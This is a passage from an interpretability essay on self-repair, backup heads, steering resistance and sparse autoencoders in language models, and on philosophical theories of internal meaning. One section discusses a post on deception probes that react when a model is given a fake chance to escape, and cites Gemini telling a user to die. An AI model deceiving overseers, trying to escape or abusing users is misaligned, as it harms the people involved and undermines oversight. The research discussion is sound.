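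Part of this repair involves no response from any later component. Before the network computes its logits, it divides the residual stream by a factor proportional to the stream's size. Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller, so the division scales up everything that is left. If $S$ is the factor before the removal and $S'$ the factor after it, the change is

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\mathrm{DE}_{\text{head}}$$

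If a word has a logit of 10, a head adds 0.5 of that, and the ratio is 1.02, removing the head changes the logit to 9.5 × 1.02 = 9.69. The logit falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5, although every other component adds the same amount as before. Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling makes up for roughly 30% of a head's direct effect on average, and they treat the figure as a rough indication. They suspect that other cases of self-repair may also be side effects of putting the network in states that no input produces.

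Another part comes from components that were already opposing the head before it was removed. Suppose a head adds $x$ to a logit and a later neuron responds by adding $-0.7x$. Removing the head also removes the neuron's response, so the logit falls by only $0.3x$. Rushing and Nanda found small sets of neurons that do this, though the neurons differ from prompt to prompt. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) argues that this opposition is always present in the intact model and that removing a head only reveals it.

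*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) separates these sources in GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2, by measuring the effect of storing ten attention heads at lower numerical precision. The heads' direct contribution fell by 1.70 logits, but the output fell by only 0.54. Weaker suppression by other heads, the net response of the remaining components and the rescaling step together account for the difference to within 0.001 logits. The output score alone would show only the 0.54 drop.

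### Interaction effects

Backup heads are also hard to find in an intact network, because a component's measured effect depends on what the rest of the network is doing at the time. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, work out this dependence for activation patching. Let $Y$ be the logit difference, $x$ the original input, $x'$ the counterfactual, and $m$ and $m'$ a component's activations on each. Researchers can patch in two directions:

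$$\mathrm{NIE} = Y(x, m) - Y(x, m'), \qquad \mathrm{PIE} = Y(x', m) - Y(x', m')$$

The natural indirect effect (NIE) is the loss from putting the counterfactual activation into the original run, and the pure indirect effect (PIE) is the gain from putting the original activation into the counterfactual run. Their difference, NIE − PIE, is the interaction term. In the toy circuit where $C$ switches on if either $A$ or $B$ does, with 1 for on and 0 for off, patching $A$ alone gives an NIE of 0, a PIE of 1 and an interaction of −1. The interaction is zero when the effects of the component and of everything that bypasses it add up.

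In GPT-2 small, Name Mover Head 9.9 has a PIE of 2.575, the largest of any head, but an interaction of −2.281, so patching it in the usual direction lowers the logit difference by only 0.294. The four backup heads that behave like Name Movers rank between 4th and 12th of the 144 heads by PIE, but between 15th and 128th by NIE. But the PIE ranking misses nearly all the heads that detect the repeated name, because these contribute only when other heads are processing the same sentence.

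Groups of heads also interact. Patching all 144 heads at once lowers the logit difference by 3.68, while patching only the 26 heads in Wang and colleagues' circuit lowers it by 4.75. Patching the other heads lowers the logit difference by 1.44 when the circuit is intact but raises it by 1.08 when the circuit is also patched, so neither number alone describes what those heads do.

The name "backup" also fits these results imperfectly. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues removed the Name Mover Heads, the effect of head 10.2 rose from 0.05 to 0.31, and head 11.2 went from hurting the answer (−0.36) to helping it (0.24). Three of the four backup heads that most resemble Name Movers hardly changed.

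### How researchers found the backup heads

The main objection to this evidence is that it all comes from logits. Wang and colleagues chose the eight backup heads by their effect on the logit difference. McGrath and colleagues, like Rushing and Nanda, did read later components, but only along the direction that raises one word's logit. Vaidyanathan and colleagues scored every intervention by the logit difference. A skeptic of internal measurements can therefore say the studies show only that one output measurement can mislead and that further output measurements correct it.

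*Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) supports this reading. It scores heads in GPT-2 small first by the effect of removing each one from the intact model, and then by how much that effect grows once the three Name Mover Heads are gone. The probability that a randomly chosen backup head scored higher than a randomly chosen other head was 0.60 for the first score and 0.94 for the second, where 0.5 is chance. Removing the Name Mover Heads was another intervention, and it exposed the backups much as freezing the backup in the three-equation network exposed the sender's effect on the output.

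The objection is right that outputs could give evidence of backup heads, but looking inside the model still has some advantages, including a practical one. A set of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, too many to remove each in turn, so Wang and colleagues had to sample. Their random samples suggested that the circuit was complete, but a search for failures found sets of heads whose removal left the circuit and the full model as much as 3.09 apart in logit difference, or 87% of the original value. Reading the later components after a single removal shows directly which of them changed.

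Later activations can also show what later components replace when a layer is removed. McGrath and colleagues point out that the responding layer might restore only the logit, or might also restore information that other layers would have read from the missing layer. Both cases can give the same logit. The researchers left open whether features show the same kind of repair, and testing this would require measuring later features.

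We can find that a later component changed without describing its role, but the claim that it took over the job of moving names depends on that description. Rushing and Nanda report a reason for caution here. On ordinary text, the backup heads sometimes move names even when the Name Movers are intact, so "backup" may describe what the heads do in one type of sentence better than it describes the heads in general.

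### Layers that cancel each other

Other experiments measure how later layers respond without using logits. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared what neighboring layers add to the residual stream, using cosine similarity, which is 1 if two additions point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. Over about 100,000 tokens, the average similarity between neighboring layers was about −0.2, and some pairs went as low as −0.4. Layers further apart did not oppose each other on average. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions would almost never have a similarity as low as −0.1.

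A negative similarity could arise because some earlier state drives both layers. To test for this, Patrawala and colleagues took the vector $a$ that one layer adds and added $\alpha a$ to the next layer's input, varying $\alpha$ from −1, which deletes the contribution, to 1, which doubles it. They then measured the similarity between $a$ and the next layer's new output. The similarity fell nearly linearly as $\alpha$ increased. When they deleted $a$, the next layer sometimes added a vector that pointed partly in the same direction as $a$, most strongly in the early layers.

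They also estimated how the next layer responds to a small push along different directions. For layers that showed the effect, the responses to the strongest directions in $a$ fell into two groups. In one, a push of 1 drew a response of about −1, so the next layer canceled the push. In the other, the response was about 0.5, so the next layer strengthened the push. For neighboring layers without the effect, most responses were close to zero.

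This finding holds despite the objection, because the intervention is a scaled copy of a vector the network computed, the score is an angle between two internal vectors, and nobody had to interpret either one. An output measurement would have trouble detecting the effect, because what one layer writes and the next erases can influence the output only through that next layer.

Patrawala and colleagues found the pattern in only five of seven families of open models. GPT-2 was one of the two without it, so the pattern cannot explain the backup heads. The researchers suggest that one layer adds several candidate features and the next removes those that do not fit the context, but say they did not test this explanation. The measurements show that layers oppose each other, but not that the erased content was mistaken.

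### Steering that later layers undo

If later layers cancel part of what an earlier one adds, they may also cancel what a researcher adds. Patrawala and colleagues suggest this may be why steering often takes very large values, up to ten times the highest a feature reaches on its own. *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (2026) proposes a related account, in which ordinary activations lie in separate regions, later layers pull a disturbed activation back into one of them, and steering succeeds when it pushes the activation into a different region.

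Readings from later layers can help explain why steering fails. *Subliminal Clocks* (2026) studied diffusion language models, which refine a whole stretch of text over many steps instead of writing it word by word. It steered the part of the activations that tracks how far the process has gone, and steering at early layers had no effect. That could mean either that the model does not use the early signal or that later layers undo the change. Probes at later layers supported the second explanation. After a change at layer 6, their readings drifted back until they nearly matched those of an unsteered run in the final blocks, although steering toward extreme values left a lasting difference. The probes read a quantity defined by the refinement process and not by the output words, so the objection does not undermine this result either. However, a probe misses any change outside the direction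 it reads.

Resistance to steering is most visible when it appears in the model's text. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked Meta's Llama 3.3 70B to explain everyday and academic topics while they boosted an unrelated feature at every token. In one run, they asked about probability and boosted a feature for body positions. The model began with standing, sitting and lying, wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!", and then explained probability while the steering was still active.

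Another language model, Claude 4.5 Haiku, divided the answers into attempts and graded them. Of 4,877 steered answers, 7.4% contained a restart, and 3.8% contained a restart that improved the answer. None of the 7,892 answers without steering contained a restart. Four smaller models had successful restarts in under 1% of steered answers.

McKenzie and colleagues then picked 26 features inside the model whose activity differed between answers matched to their questions and answers shuffled among the questions. Across 146 episodes, these features were 4.4 times as active during the off-topic stretch as in runs with no restart. Setting them to zero reduced the share of answers with a restart from 7.4% to 5.5%. Removing random features with similar activity did not reduce successful restarts.

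This experiment supports the view less than the restarts might suggest. McKenzie and colleagues gave the off-topic beginnings to the model without any steering and let it continue. It restarted in 7 to 13.5% of cases, more often than the steered model did in a matched comparison, so the visible text is enough to cause a restart. Staying on topic afterward is harder to explain. Steered text scored an average of 8.7 out of 100 with no text before it, 30.4 after a clean on-topic passage of matching length, and 54.5 when the model wrote it after its own restart. Recent on-topic text therefore explains about half of the improvement. McKenzie and colleagues cannot yet say whether the rest comes from internal mechanisms or from the particular wording of the correction. All the scores are judgments of outputs, and so is the test of what the 26 features do.

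### Equal outputs by different routes

Sparse autoencoders provide a test in which researchers deliberately matched the outputs and then compared the later activations. Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, argue that the standard training method wastes features on details of the activation that make little difference to the network's predictions. They instead insert the autoencoder's reconstruction into the network, let the later layers run with their weights frozen, and train on the result:

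$$L_{\text{e2e}} = \mathrm{KL}(\hat y, y) + \phi\,\lVert z\rVert_1$$

Here $y$ is the network's ordinary prediction, $\hat y$ is its prediction with the reconstruction in place, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. The last term is the usual sparsity penalty, where $z$ is the features' activity and $\phi$ is the penalty's strength.

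Braun and colleagues saw a risk in this. The reconstruction might give the right predictions by a route that the network does not normally take, for example by using a transformation in a later layer that usually serves another purpose. They therefore trained a third kind of autoencoder with an added penalty on every layer between the insertion point $l$ and the output:

$$L_{\text{downstream}} = \frac{\beta}{L-l}\sum_{k=l+1}^{L-1} \lVert \hat a^{(k)} - a^{(k)}\rVert_2^2$$

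Here $a^{(k)}$ is the ordinary activation at layer $k$, $\hat a^{(k)}$ is the activation with the reconstruction in place, $L$ is the number of layers, and $\beta$ is the penalty's weight. The penalty measures an intervention's effect inside the model and is used as a training signal.

They compared the three kinds at layer 6 of GPT-2 small, choosing versions that raise the model's prediction error by similar amounts. The model's ordinary error on the same text is 3.139.

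| Training signal | Features active per token | Features in use overall | Rise in prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuild the activation | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.145 |
| Match the output | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.144 |
| Match the output and later layers | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.125 |

With equal numbers of active features, both new kinds of autoencoder raised the error less than 45% as much as the standard kind did. Judged by outputs, training on the output alone therefore works very well. But the autoencoder trained only on outputs left activations at every later layer much further from their ordinary values than the other two did. Retraining it from a different random start also gave quite different features, while the other two kinds found similar features each time. Many different sets of features can produce the same predictions, so comparing outputs gives no reason to prefer one set.

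The added penalty removed most of this freedom. The third autoencoder's errors in the later layers were about as small as the standard kind's, and it still needed about half as many active features per token.

The objection about logits applies less to this result than to the backup heads, because Braun and colleagues held the outputs equal and found a difference in unlabeled later activations. However, the distance between activations does not by itself prove that the network computed its answer differently, since part of the error at later layers may be left over from layer 6, and every later component may ignore it. Braun and colleagues also note that the penalty may bring back some features that matter little to the predictions. Instability between training runs is better evidence that outputs do not determine the choice of features.

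### Predictions about later states

A change in a later activation is more informative when a researcher has predicted it. Hu and colleagues call for predictions about downstream quantities when a researcher moves from showing that a component matters to claiming what role it plays. This is part of their set of principles for moving from an observation to a claim about a mechanism. They also hold that every inference depends on how the researcher measured, and that researchers should treat their choice of unit, such as a head or a feature, as a hypothesis and check whether the network uses the information they find in it. After identifying the roles of components, researchers should work out how those roles depend on each other and look for what stays the same across models and conditions.

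Hu and colleagues take their examples from neuroscience, where the same problem arose earlier. Briefly silencing one song region in zebra finches disrupts singing at once, but birds with permanent damage to that region recover. The immediate disruption comes partly from disturbing other regions that receive signals from the silenced one, so it does not show what the silenced region does.

An experiment on mice shows how intermediate measurements can be used to distinguish between explanations. While a mouse waits to make a movement, neurons in a motor area on both sides of its brain show activity that predicts the movement. Each side might sustain this activity alone, both might hold redundant copies, or the two might depend on each other. When researchers briefly silenced one side, its activity was disrupted but soon returned to the usual pattern. When they silenced both, the activity had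 not recovered by the end of the wait. This suggested that either side can maintain the activity and that the connection between them lets one side restore the other's. The researchers drew this conclusion from the neurons' activity during the wait, before the mice moved.

The S-Inhibition Heads in GPT-2 small allow a similar comparison. On Wang and colleagues' account, these heads turn the Name Mover Heads away from the repeated name. A rival account might be that they merely signal that a name is due. Removing them would lower the logit difference on either account, so that score cannot separate the two. But removing them should move attention from "Mary" to the first "John" on the first account, and away from both names on the second. Wang and colleagues saw it move to "John". A researcher could also have checked the logit for "John" separately, which should rise only on the first account.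 The attention result also favors the first account only if Name Mover Heads copy the names they attend to, which Wang and colleagues established partly from logits.

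## The case that dependence on behavior is only postponed

When Wang and colleagues saw the Name Mover Heads' attention shift toward the first "John", they took it as a step toward the wrong answer. They could do so only because they already believed that these heads copy what they attend to, and they believed it partly because of what the heads did to the logits. On the postponement view, every internal measurement has this weakness. The argument has three premises:

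1. An internal measurement supports a claim about the sender's role only if the researcher has a label for the receiver.
2. Researchers establish that label by the receiver's effect on the model's outputs, or by its effect on a still later state that they labeled in the same way.
3. A chain of labels that each rest on a later state must come to an end.

It follows that the chain ends in behavior, and that internal measurements rest on behavior however many steps lie in between.

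The claim that the chain must end is the easiest to accept. During one pass through a transformer, a component affects only later ones, and GPT-2 small has 12 layers. A brain has feedback loops, so the labels of two regions might depend on each other, but a single pass through GPT-2 has no loops. It is less clear that internal measurements need labels at all, or that the labels come from outputs.

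### Claims that need no label

Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, describes Moniac, a computer that models the UK economy with water in tanks. The water levels stand for quantities such as national income, imports and tax. Someone who didn't know this could still open a valve, watch the level fall in another tank, and conclude that the valve controls that level. They would need to know what the levels stand for to conclude anything about taxes and imports. Shea uses the machine to show that we can always give a full causal account of such a system without mentioning what its states mean.

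Claims about neural networks divide in the same way. The finding that neighboring layers in several open models partly cancel each other needed no label, because the researchers only compared the directions of two vectors. The finding that patching the S-Inhibition Heads moves three later heads' attention from "Mary" to the first "John" needs no label either, since anyone can see which word each attention weight belongs to. But the claim that the S-Inhibition Heads keep the model from copying the wrong name depends on what the three later heads do with the word they attend to.

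So the argument applies to claims about a component's role, which are usually the ones researchers want to make, but not to claims that one component influences another.

### Where the labels in GPT-2 small came from

Wang and colleagues reported their evidence for each class of head, so we can check whether they based the labels on model outputs. The table leaves out three heads with blurrier attention patterns (0.10, 5.8 and 5.9), which they grouped with the Duplicate Token Heads and the Induction Heads.

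| Heads | How the researchers found them | What the name rests on |
|---|---|---|
| Name Mover (9.6, 9.9, 10.0) | Patching their direct path to the logits lowers the logit difference | Attention to the right name, and a copy score above 95% (under 20% for an average head) |
| Negative Name Mover (10.7, 11.10) | The same patch raises the logit difference | The direction of that effect, and a negative copy score of 98% |
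| S-Inhibition (7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10) | Logit difference, through the Name Mover Heads' queries | The change in the Name Mover Heads' attention |
| Duplicate Token (0.1, 3.0) | Logit difference, through the S-Inhibition Heads' values | Their own attention, to the earlier copy of the same word |
| Induction (5.5, 6.9) | Logit difference, through the S-Inhibition Heads' values | Their own attention, and their push toward the next word in a repeated sequence |
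| Previous Token (2.2, 4.11) | Logit difference, through the Induction Heads' keys | Their own attention, to the word just before |
| Backup Name Mover (eight heads) | Direct effect on the logit difference once the Name Mover Heads are gone | That same effect |

The postponement view is right about how the researchers found the heads, since they added every class to the circuit based on its effect on the logit difference. But researchers can still use other evidence to name a head they found through the logits.

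For the Name Mover Heads, much of that evidence is the copy score. To calculate it, Wang and colleagues took the residual stream at the position of a name, just after the first layer's perceptron. They multiplied this list of numbers, $x$, by the head's own matrix $W_{OV}$, which determines what the head writes when it attends to a given token. They then multiplied the result by $W_U$, the matrix that turns the stream into logits:

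$$W_U\,W_{OV}\,x$$

Apart from a rescaling step, this gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. The copy score is the share of 1,000 samples in which the original name ranked among the top five tokens. For the Negative Name Mover Heads, the researchers reversed the sign of $W_{OV}$ and got a copy score of 98%, compared with 12% for an average head.

The copy score is hard to fit into the postponement argument, because computing it doesn't require the model to complete any text. Defenders can reply that interpreting the score requires $W_U$, which relates activations to words. But $W_U$ is a fixed set of weights that doesn't depend on what the model writes. If weights count as behavior, so does nearly everything in the network, and the argument's conclusion becomes true by definition.

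The score supports only part of the label, because it shows what a head would write if it attended perfectly to a name. It doesn't show that the head attends to names in these sentences or that the answer depends on what the head writes. Wang and colleagues used attention weights to show that the heads attend to the right name. In 500 samples, they found that the more a head attended to a name, the further its output pointed toward that name's logit, with a correlation above 0.81. Only the patching experiments showed that the answer depends on these heads.

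The evidence for the Duplicate Token and Previous Token names comes from attention patterns. On Wang and colleagues' random strings of tokens, heads 4.11 and 2.2 scored highest in the network for attending to the previous token, and heads 3.0 and 0.1 were among the top three for attending to the earlier copy of the current token. Neither test involves a logit or a later component, so these names are counterexamples to the claim that labels come from effects on outputs or later states.

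But the names cover only part of what the researchers believe about these heads. An attention pattern shows where a head gets its information, not what the rest of the network does with it. Wang and colleagues proposed that the Duplicate Token and Induction Heads supply the position signal that the S-Inhibition Heads pass on, and they returned to the logits to test this. When they patched in the Duplicate Token and Induction Heads' outputs from sentences with an altered position signal, the logit difference fell by at least 88% as much as when they patched the S-Inhibition Heads directly. Changing the repeated name but keeping its position gave less than 8% of that drop.

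The Induction Heads show that a head's name may not describe its role in a particular task. The usual definition of an induction head comes from earlier work on repeated random sequences. Heads 5.5 and 6.9 fit it, since their attention scores are among the top five in the network and their contributions to the next token are among the top 20. From the label, one would expect them to help the model continue a repeated sequence. But in the sentences about Mary and John, the model seems to use their output as a pointer to where the first "John" was, and Wang and colleagues did not work out how.

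A component's role can also depend on which later input receives its output. In the same study, heads 0.1 and 3.0 help the model answer correctly through the S-Inhibition Heads' values but hinder it through the keys.

The premise about labels is therefore too strong. Researchers can often learn where a head reads from, and sometimes what it would write, without measuring an output. But to learn what the rest of the network does with that information, Wang and colleagues relied on the logit difference nearly every time. Only for the S-Inhibition Heads did they look at the Name Mover Heads' attention instead, and they needed the Name Mover label to interpret it.

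### Philosophical theories of what gives a state its meaning

The history of one study shows only what its researchers did, but philosophers have proposed more general reasons to think that an internal state's meaning depends on how something uses it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, teleological theories hold that what a mental state is about depends at least partly on functions, such as those of the systems that produce or use it.

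One motivation for these theories is that correlation alone doesn't determine meaning. If a state in an animal's brain occurs when an eagle is near, it also occurs when "an eagle or a crow" is near. Shea points out that the broader condition is always at least as probable, so a theory on which states mean whatever they best indicate would tend to assign the wrong meaning. Labels that researchers give to a feature after reading the texts that activate it have the same problem, because many descriptions fit the same texts.

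The philosopher Ruth Millikan, whose work shaped this tradition, looks instead at the consumer, the system that responds to a signal. David Papineau explains the idea in *Teleosemantics* (2016) with monkeys' alarm calls. The monkeys run into trees when they hear one call, look up when they hear another and look down when they hear a third. On this theory, the first call means "leopard" because running into a tree helps a monkey survive when a leopard is near. The listeners' response determines the call's meaning, regardless of what prompted the caller.

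If we apply this to GPT-2 small, the S-Inhibition Heads produce the signal and the Name Mover Heads consume it. The signal means something like "the repeated name was here" if the Name Mover Heads' response, avoiding that position, is right when the repeated name was there. A monkey's response is right if it helps the monkey survive, and the natural standard for the Name Mover Heads is whether the model predicts the next word well, since training on that task shaped them. So the signal's meaning depends on the model's output, through the Name Mover Heads.

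One could stop a step earlier and let the Name Mover Heads' own activations fix the meaning. Shea considers this move for brains, where each layer of processing could count as the consumer of the layer below. But each layer's outputs would then be further representations, and Shea doubts that anyone could say what makes them successful without circularity. If this is right, a chain of labels cannot end at an internal state. This is the best support for the postponement argument in the philosophical literature.

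Rosa Cao (2012) is more skeptical about consumers inside a system. Cao requires a receiver of meaningful signals to be able to act on them for its own benefit and to have some flexibility in how it responds. On Cao's view, neurons and groups of neurons have so little of either that they could receive only "vanishingly little" content, and the best example of a system that uses meaningful information is "the whole organism" (quoted in *Evolving Enactivism*). An attention head seems to meet these requirements no better than a neuron does, since it applies the same fixed matrices to every input and does not benefit from doing so.

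Taken literally, though, Cao's view implies more than the postponement argument needs. If parts of a system carry almost no meaning, then almost no label like "moves names" is true of an internal part, whatever the model outputs. Researchers could still use the label as shorthand for a causal role, as most of them probably do already.

Shea's theory doesn't need to identify downstream consumers, and Shea's book counts this as an advantage, although *The Concept of Representation in ML*, a 2026 paper that links these theories to interpretability, credits Shea with an emphasis on them. In Shea's account, meaning depends on what the whole system does. The system's "task functions" are outcomes that it brings about reliably across different circumstances and that some process, such as natural selection or learning from feedback, has stabilized. The meaning of an internal state is whatever it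 must track if we are to explain how the system achieves those outcomes. A state can be about another internal state instead of the outside world, provided that some of the system's functions extend beyond the system.

Shea's account partly supports the postponement view, because it holds that no internal state has a meaning unless the whole system has functions, and those show in what the system does. But it also undermines that view, because Shea insists that different internal processes can produce the same behavior. Someone might multiply two numbers by long multiplication, and a machine might give the same answers from a stored table. Which method a system uses is a fact about its internal workings that its answers need not reveal, so on this theory behavior is necessary for meaning but not enough.

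David Chalmers is more cautious about use-based theories of meaning in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025). He notes that people who alter a unit and look for changes, especially in outputs, are following the principle that a state's meaning depends on its use. But few philosophers think that use alone, or information alone, gives a complete theory of meaning, so a complete argument that dependence on behavior is only postponed can't assume that use alone determines meaning.

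These theories are about what makes a label true, while the postponement argument is about how researchers discover that it is true. Shea explicitly separates these two questions. A label could be true because of what the model does, even if researchers discover it some other way. Similarly, a key fits a lock because of the lock's shape, but a locksmith may identify the key from the number stamped on it. So even if Millikan or Shea is right about meaning, researchers might not have to measure an output to learn a particular label.

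Shea's advice on finding out what a state means does give behavior a large role. Researchers should look at what a system does well, work out which procedures could produce it, and then look inside the system for evidence of one of them. Shea also says that information matters only if later processes use it. In one of Shea's examples, neuroscientists had widely assumed that a signal in the lateral intraparietal area of the brain was important. That assumption weakened when others knocked out the signal with a drug and behavior didn't change. Given the evidence of self-repair in language models, we should treat this kind of result with care. Measuring the rest of the system could help show whether other parts had compensated.

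### Altering a part and watching the whole

Carl Craver, a philosopher of neuroscience, bases the role of behavior on a theory of explanation rather than a theory of meaning. In his account, a part belongs to the mechanism for a phenomenon if researchers can change the phenomenon by altering the part and change the part by producing the phenomenon. A neuroscientist tests the first condition by silencing a brain region and observing the animal's behavior, and the second by giving the animal a task and recording from the region. Patching an attention head and reading the logits tests the first condition.

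Williams and colleagues draw on Craver and other philosophers of mechanism to object to a sharp contrast between mechanistic and behavioral research. These philosophers hold that a mechanism is always a mechanism for something, and that behavior helps narrow down the possible mechanisms. Williams and colleagues want researchers to map unexpected behavior in unusual cases and look for patterns of breakdown that would reveal a particular algorithm. Sharkey and colleagues give behavior a similar priority when they define understanding as the ability to use knowledge of a network's mechanisms to predict its behavior or achieve other practical goals.

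But Craver's account doesn't require the phenomenon to be a model's output. Williams and colleagues themselves stress that mechanisms are nested. A neuron's firing can be a step in a larger mechanism, and it can also be a phenomenon explained by the opening and closing of channels in the cell's membrane. Similarly, a researcher can treat the Name Mover Heads' preferential attention to "Mary" as the phenomenon and the S-Inhibition Heads as parts of the mechanism that produces it. The researcher can then patch the S-Inhibition Heads and measure the effect on the Name Mover Heads' attention, without measuring the model's output. Craver's account supports the postponement view only when the phenomenon is the model's behavior.

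Research on whether language models have beliefs shows why people still want the link to behavior. As Williams and colleagues recount, researchers trained probes that could tell from a model's activations whether a statement was true, and some of them described this as extracting the model's beliefs. The philosophers Ben Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann objected that a state is a belief only if the system uses it to produce behavior that fits its content. Later researchers intervened on such states to see whether outputs changed as the label predicted. The definition of "belief" involves outputs because the word partly describes how a state guides action, which is not true of a label like "attends to the previous word".

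### Persuading people is a separate question

Ryan Greenblatt's *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* (2025), published by the AI safety research organization Redwood Research, reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. It concerns misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues aims its developers did not intend. Greenblatt imagines that developers have trained a component to report honestly what a model expects to happen. The component reports that an action would have terrible consequences, but no human can see how, even with an explanation. Greenblatt doubts that this warning would lead a company to take costly steps such as withdrawing the model, and has the same doubt about a deception probe that reacts more strongly when the model gets a fake chance to escape. Greenblatt argues that, to convince enough people, the evidence has to end in behavior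 that many humans can understand.

Greenblatt expects the internal method to fail to persuade people even if it has very strong theoretical and empirical support and its label is entirely correct. The postponement argument is about whether the label has support in the first place, so either argument could be sound without the other.

Greenblatt still sees uses for internal methods. He writes in a footnote that internal evidence might be enough if behavior supports it fairly directly, for example if researchers could read malign reasoning inside a model and that reasoning also predicted what the model did. Internal methods could also help people find an input on which the model visibly misbehaves, or test ways of removing misalignment. They could change how a company's staff use a model they have come to distrust, even if nobody outside the company is convinced.

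Readers of the post disagreed about how people would react. One compared internal evidence with recordings of the brain's electrical activity. Doctors can treat a patient who shows no outward signs because certain patterns in these recordings have proved to be early warnings. The comparison implies that behavior had to establish the link at some point. Others said that a good internal method would usually lead to behavioral evidence anyway. If a deception probe fired, researchers could investigate until they had a clear demonstration or found a false alarm. Another reader thought Greenblatt's claim needed evidence from past cases in which societies acted on a risk, such as the ban on ozone-destroying chemicals.

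One reader questioned whether behavior persuades people either. Google's Gemini once told a user to die, and the reader thought this had changed little even though it made the news. The reader suggested that agreement among leading experts might matter more, whatever kind of evidence had convinced them. Someone else replied that people working on policy in Europe do cite the incident when they argue for holding AI companies responsible. Both gave only impressions, so it is still unclear how decision-makers would respond to strong internal evidence.

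### Using a label once behavior has fixed it

Suppose the postponement argument is right about the Name Mover Heads, and researchers needed the logits to learn that these heads move names. That doesn't mean they need the logits again each time they use the label. GPT-2 small has 108 heads in its first nine layers. A researcher who already has the label could patch each of them in turn and record only where heads 9.6 and 9.9 attend. The label would depend on behavior, but no earlier output measurement would have shown which of the 108 heads shift attention from "Mary" to "John". The reply that researchers can calibrate an internal reading once and then rely on it uses the same idea.

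If the label is wrong, all the researcher's conclusions about the roles of those 108 heads are wrong too, although the measured changes in attention still hold. In that sense, the internal measurements depend on behavior. But they can detect effects that don't appear in the output, such as when a head shifts the Name Mover Heads' attention while other components hold the logit difference steady.

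Shea's theory of meaning has a similar structure. It ties meaning to a process, such as learning, that settled into a stable pattern. The system doesn't have to be in that pattern now, but it must have been in one at some time for its states to mean anything. A state can therefore keep its meaning when the behavior goes wrong, so we can say that the state misrepresented something. If meaning depended on each output separately, we couldn't describe an internal error that led to a correct answer.

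Defenders of the postponement view can reply that anyone who uses a label assumes it still applies, and that only behavior can confirm this. For example, Wang and colleagues added a sentence that mentions Mary again, such as "Mary had a good day", before the line in which John gives something away. GPT-2 small then preferred "John" 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%, and the average logit difference fell from 3.55 to 1.23. Adding a sentence that repeated "John" instead did not hurt performance. When "Mary" was repeated, the S-Inhibition Heads attended to the second "Mary" as well as the second "John", so a researcher who assumed that these heads pass on only the position of "John" would have misread them.

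The example shows that a label can fail on new inputs, but it doesn't show that only outputs can reveal the failure. The failure was also visible in the S-Inhibition Heads' attention weights, which can be read without knowing the model's output.

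## The case that later states can get their meaning without outputs

Anyone who thinks a later state can have meaning independent of the model's outputs has to explain where that meaning comes from. The main candidates are the inputs that activate the state, annotations from outside the network, the network's weights and, for a network built from a program, the program itself.

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) lists three conditions that help compare these candidates. A state represents a property if it carries information about the property, the system uses that information to do its task, and the state can misrepresent the property. The paper's example is a circuit that takes a pair of shapes and a pair of faces and computes whether both pairs match or both differ. An intermediate variable represents whether the two faces have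 the same expression. Its value depends on the faces, and the answer depends on its value. If someone forces it to the wrong value, the answer is wrong too.

### Inputs and outside annotations

Inputs can show what information a state carries, as when Wang and colleagues tested the Duplicate Token Heads on random tokens. In ordinary English, a repeated word usually comes with other patterns, such as a continuing topic, so a head that responded to one of those could be mistaken for a detector of repeated words. In a random string, repetition is almost the only pattern. The usual way of labeling features gives weaker evidence, because researchers see the texts on which a feature is most active but not the similar texts on which it is inactive.

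But as with probes, a state can carry information that the network never uses. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) imagine adding one neuron to a language model. The neuron is −1 when the subject of a sentence is masculine and +1 when it is feminine, and it connects to nothing later in the network. The label "gender of the subject" is accurate, but the model would behave identically without the neuron.

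Labels can also come from people who never looked at the network's outputs. Kendiukhov used biological pathways from three public databases to label features in Geneformer, which takes a cell's genes as input. One of the features with the most links to later features was labeled as a step in cell division. Biologists identified that step by studying cells, so the label's meaning doesn't depend on Geneformer's predictions.

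These databases covered only 53.8% of the 4,065 features that Kendiukhov traced, and the features with the most links were not significantly more likely to have a label. The labels are also biased toward biology that people have already studied. Knowing when a feature is active also doesn't show what it does. Kendiukhov found 14 features that were more active in mature cells, but amplifying nine of them moved most immature cells further from maturity.

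Researchers can also determine whether a statement is true without using the model. The statement "the sum of 35 and 34 equals 70" is false whatever a model outputs. In *Phantom Paradoxes*, Bae (2026) used 64 true and 64 false statements of this kind to find a direction that separates them in the layers of four open language models. Bae then applied the direction to logic puzzles in which statements refer to one another's truth.

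In some of these puzzles the references form a loop, so following them never settles the answer, although only one set of answers is consistent. Bae also made a version of each puzzle with the same solution but no loop, by replacing the references that closed the loop with the constants true and false. Without loops, a question whose answer was "true" scored higher along the direction than one whose answer was "false" 69% to 85% of the time, depending on the model. With loops, this happened 44% to 51% of the time, about chance.

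The result without loops supports the label, since a direction that had only picked up a peculiarity of sums would probably not work on logic puzzles. Bae didn't need the models' answers to find or test the direction, because an exhaustive search supplied the solutions.

The result with loops is harder to interpret because the models may not have worked out the answer, or may have stored it in a form that the direction misses. The direction's reading also doesn't determine a model's output. When Bae rewrote the puzzles as logical constraints that never mention truth, the direction again failed to recover the answer, but the models wrongly called these versions contradictory 36.4 percentage points less often than the puzzles with loops.

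### Weights and known programs

A network's weights determine what each state computes on every possible input, including inputs that nobody has tried. Geiger and colleagues describe a small network, with weights chosen by hand, for the task with shapes and faces. It takes four numbers, $x_1$ to $x_4$, and two units in its first hidden layer compute

$$h_1 = \max(0,\; x_1 - x_2), \qquad h_2 = \max(0,\; x_2 - x_1)$$

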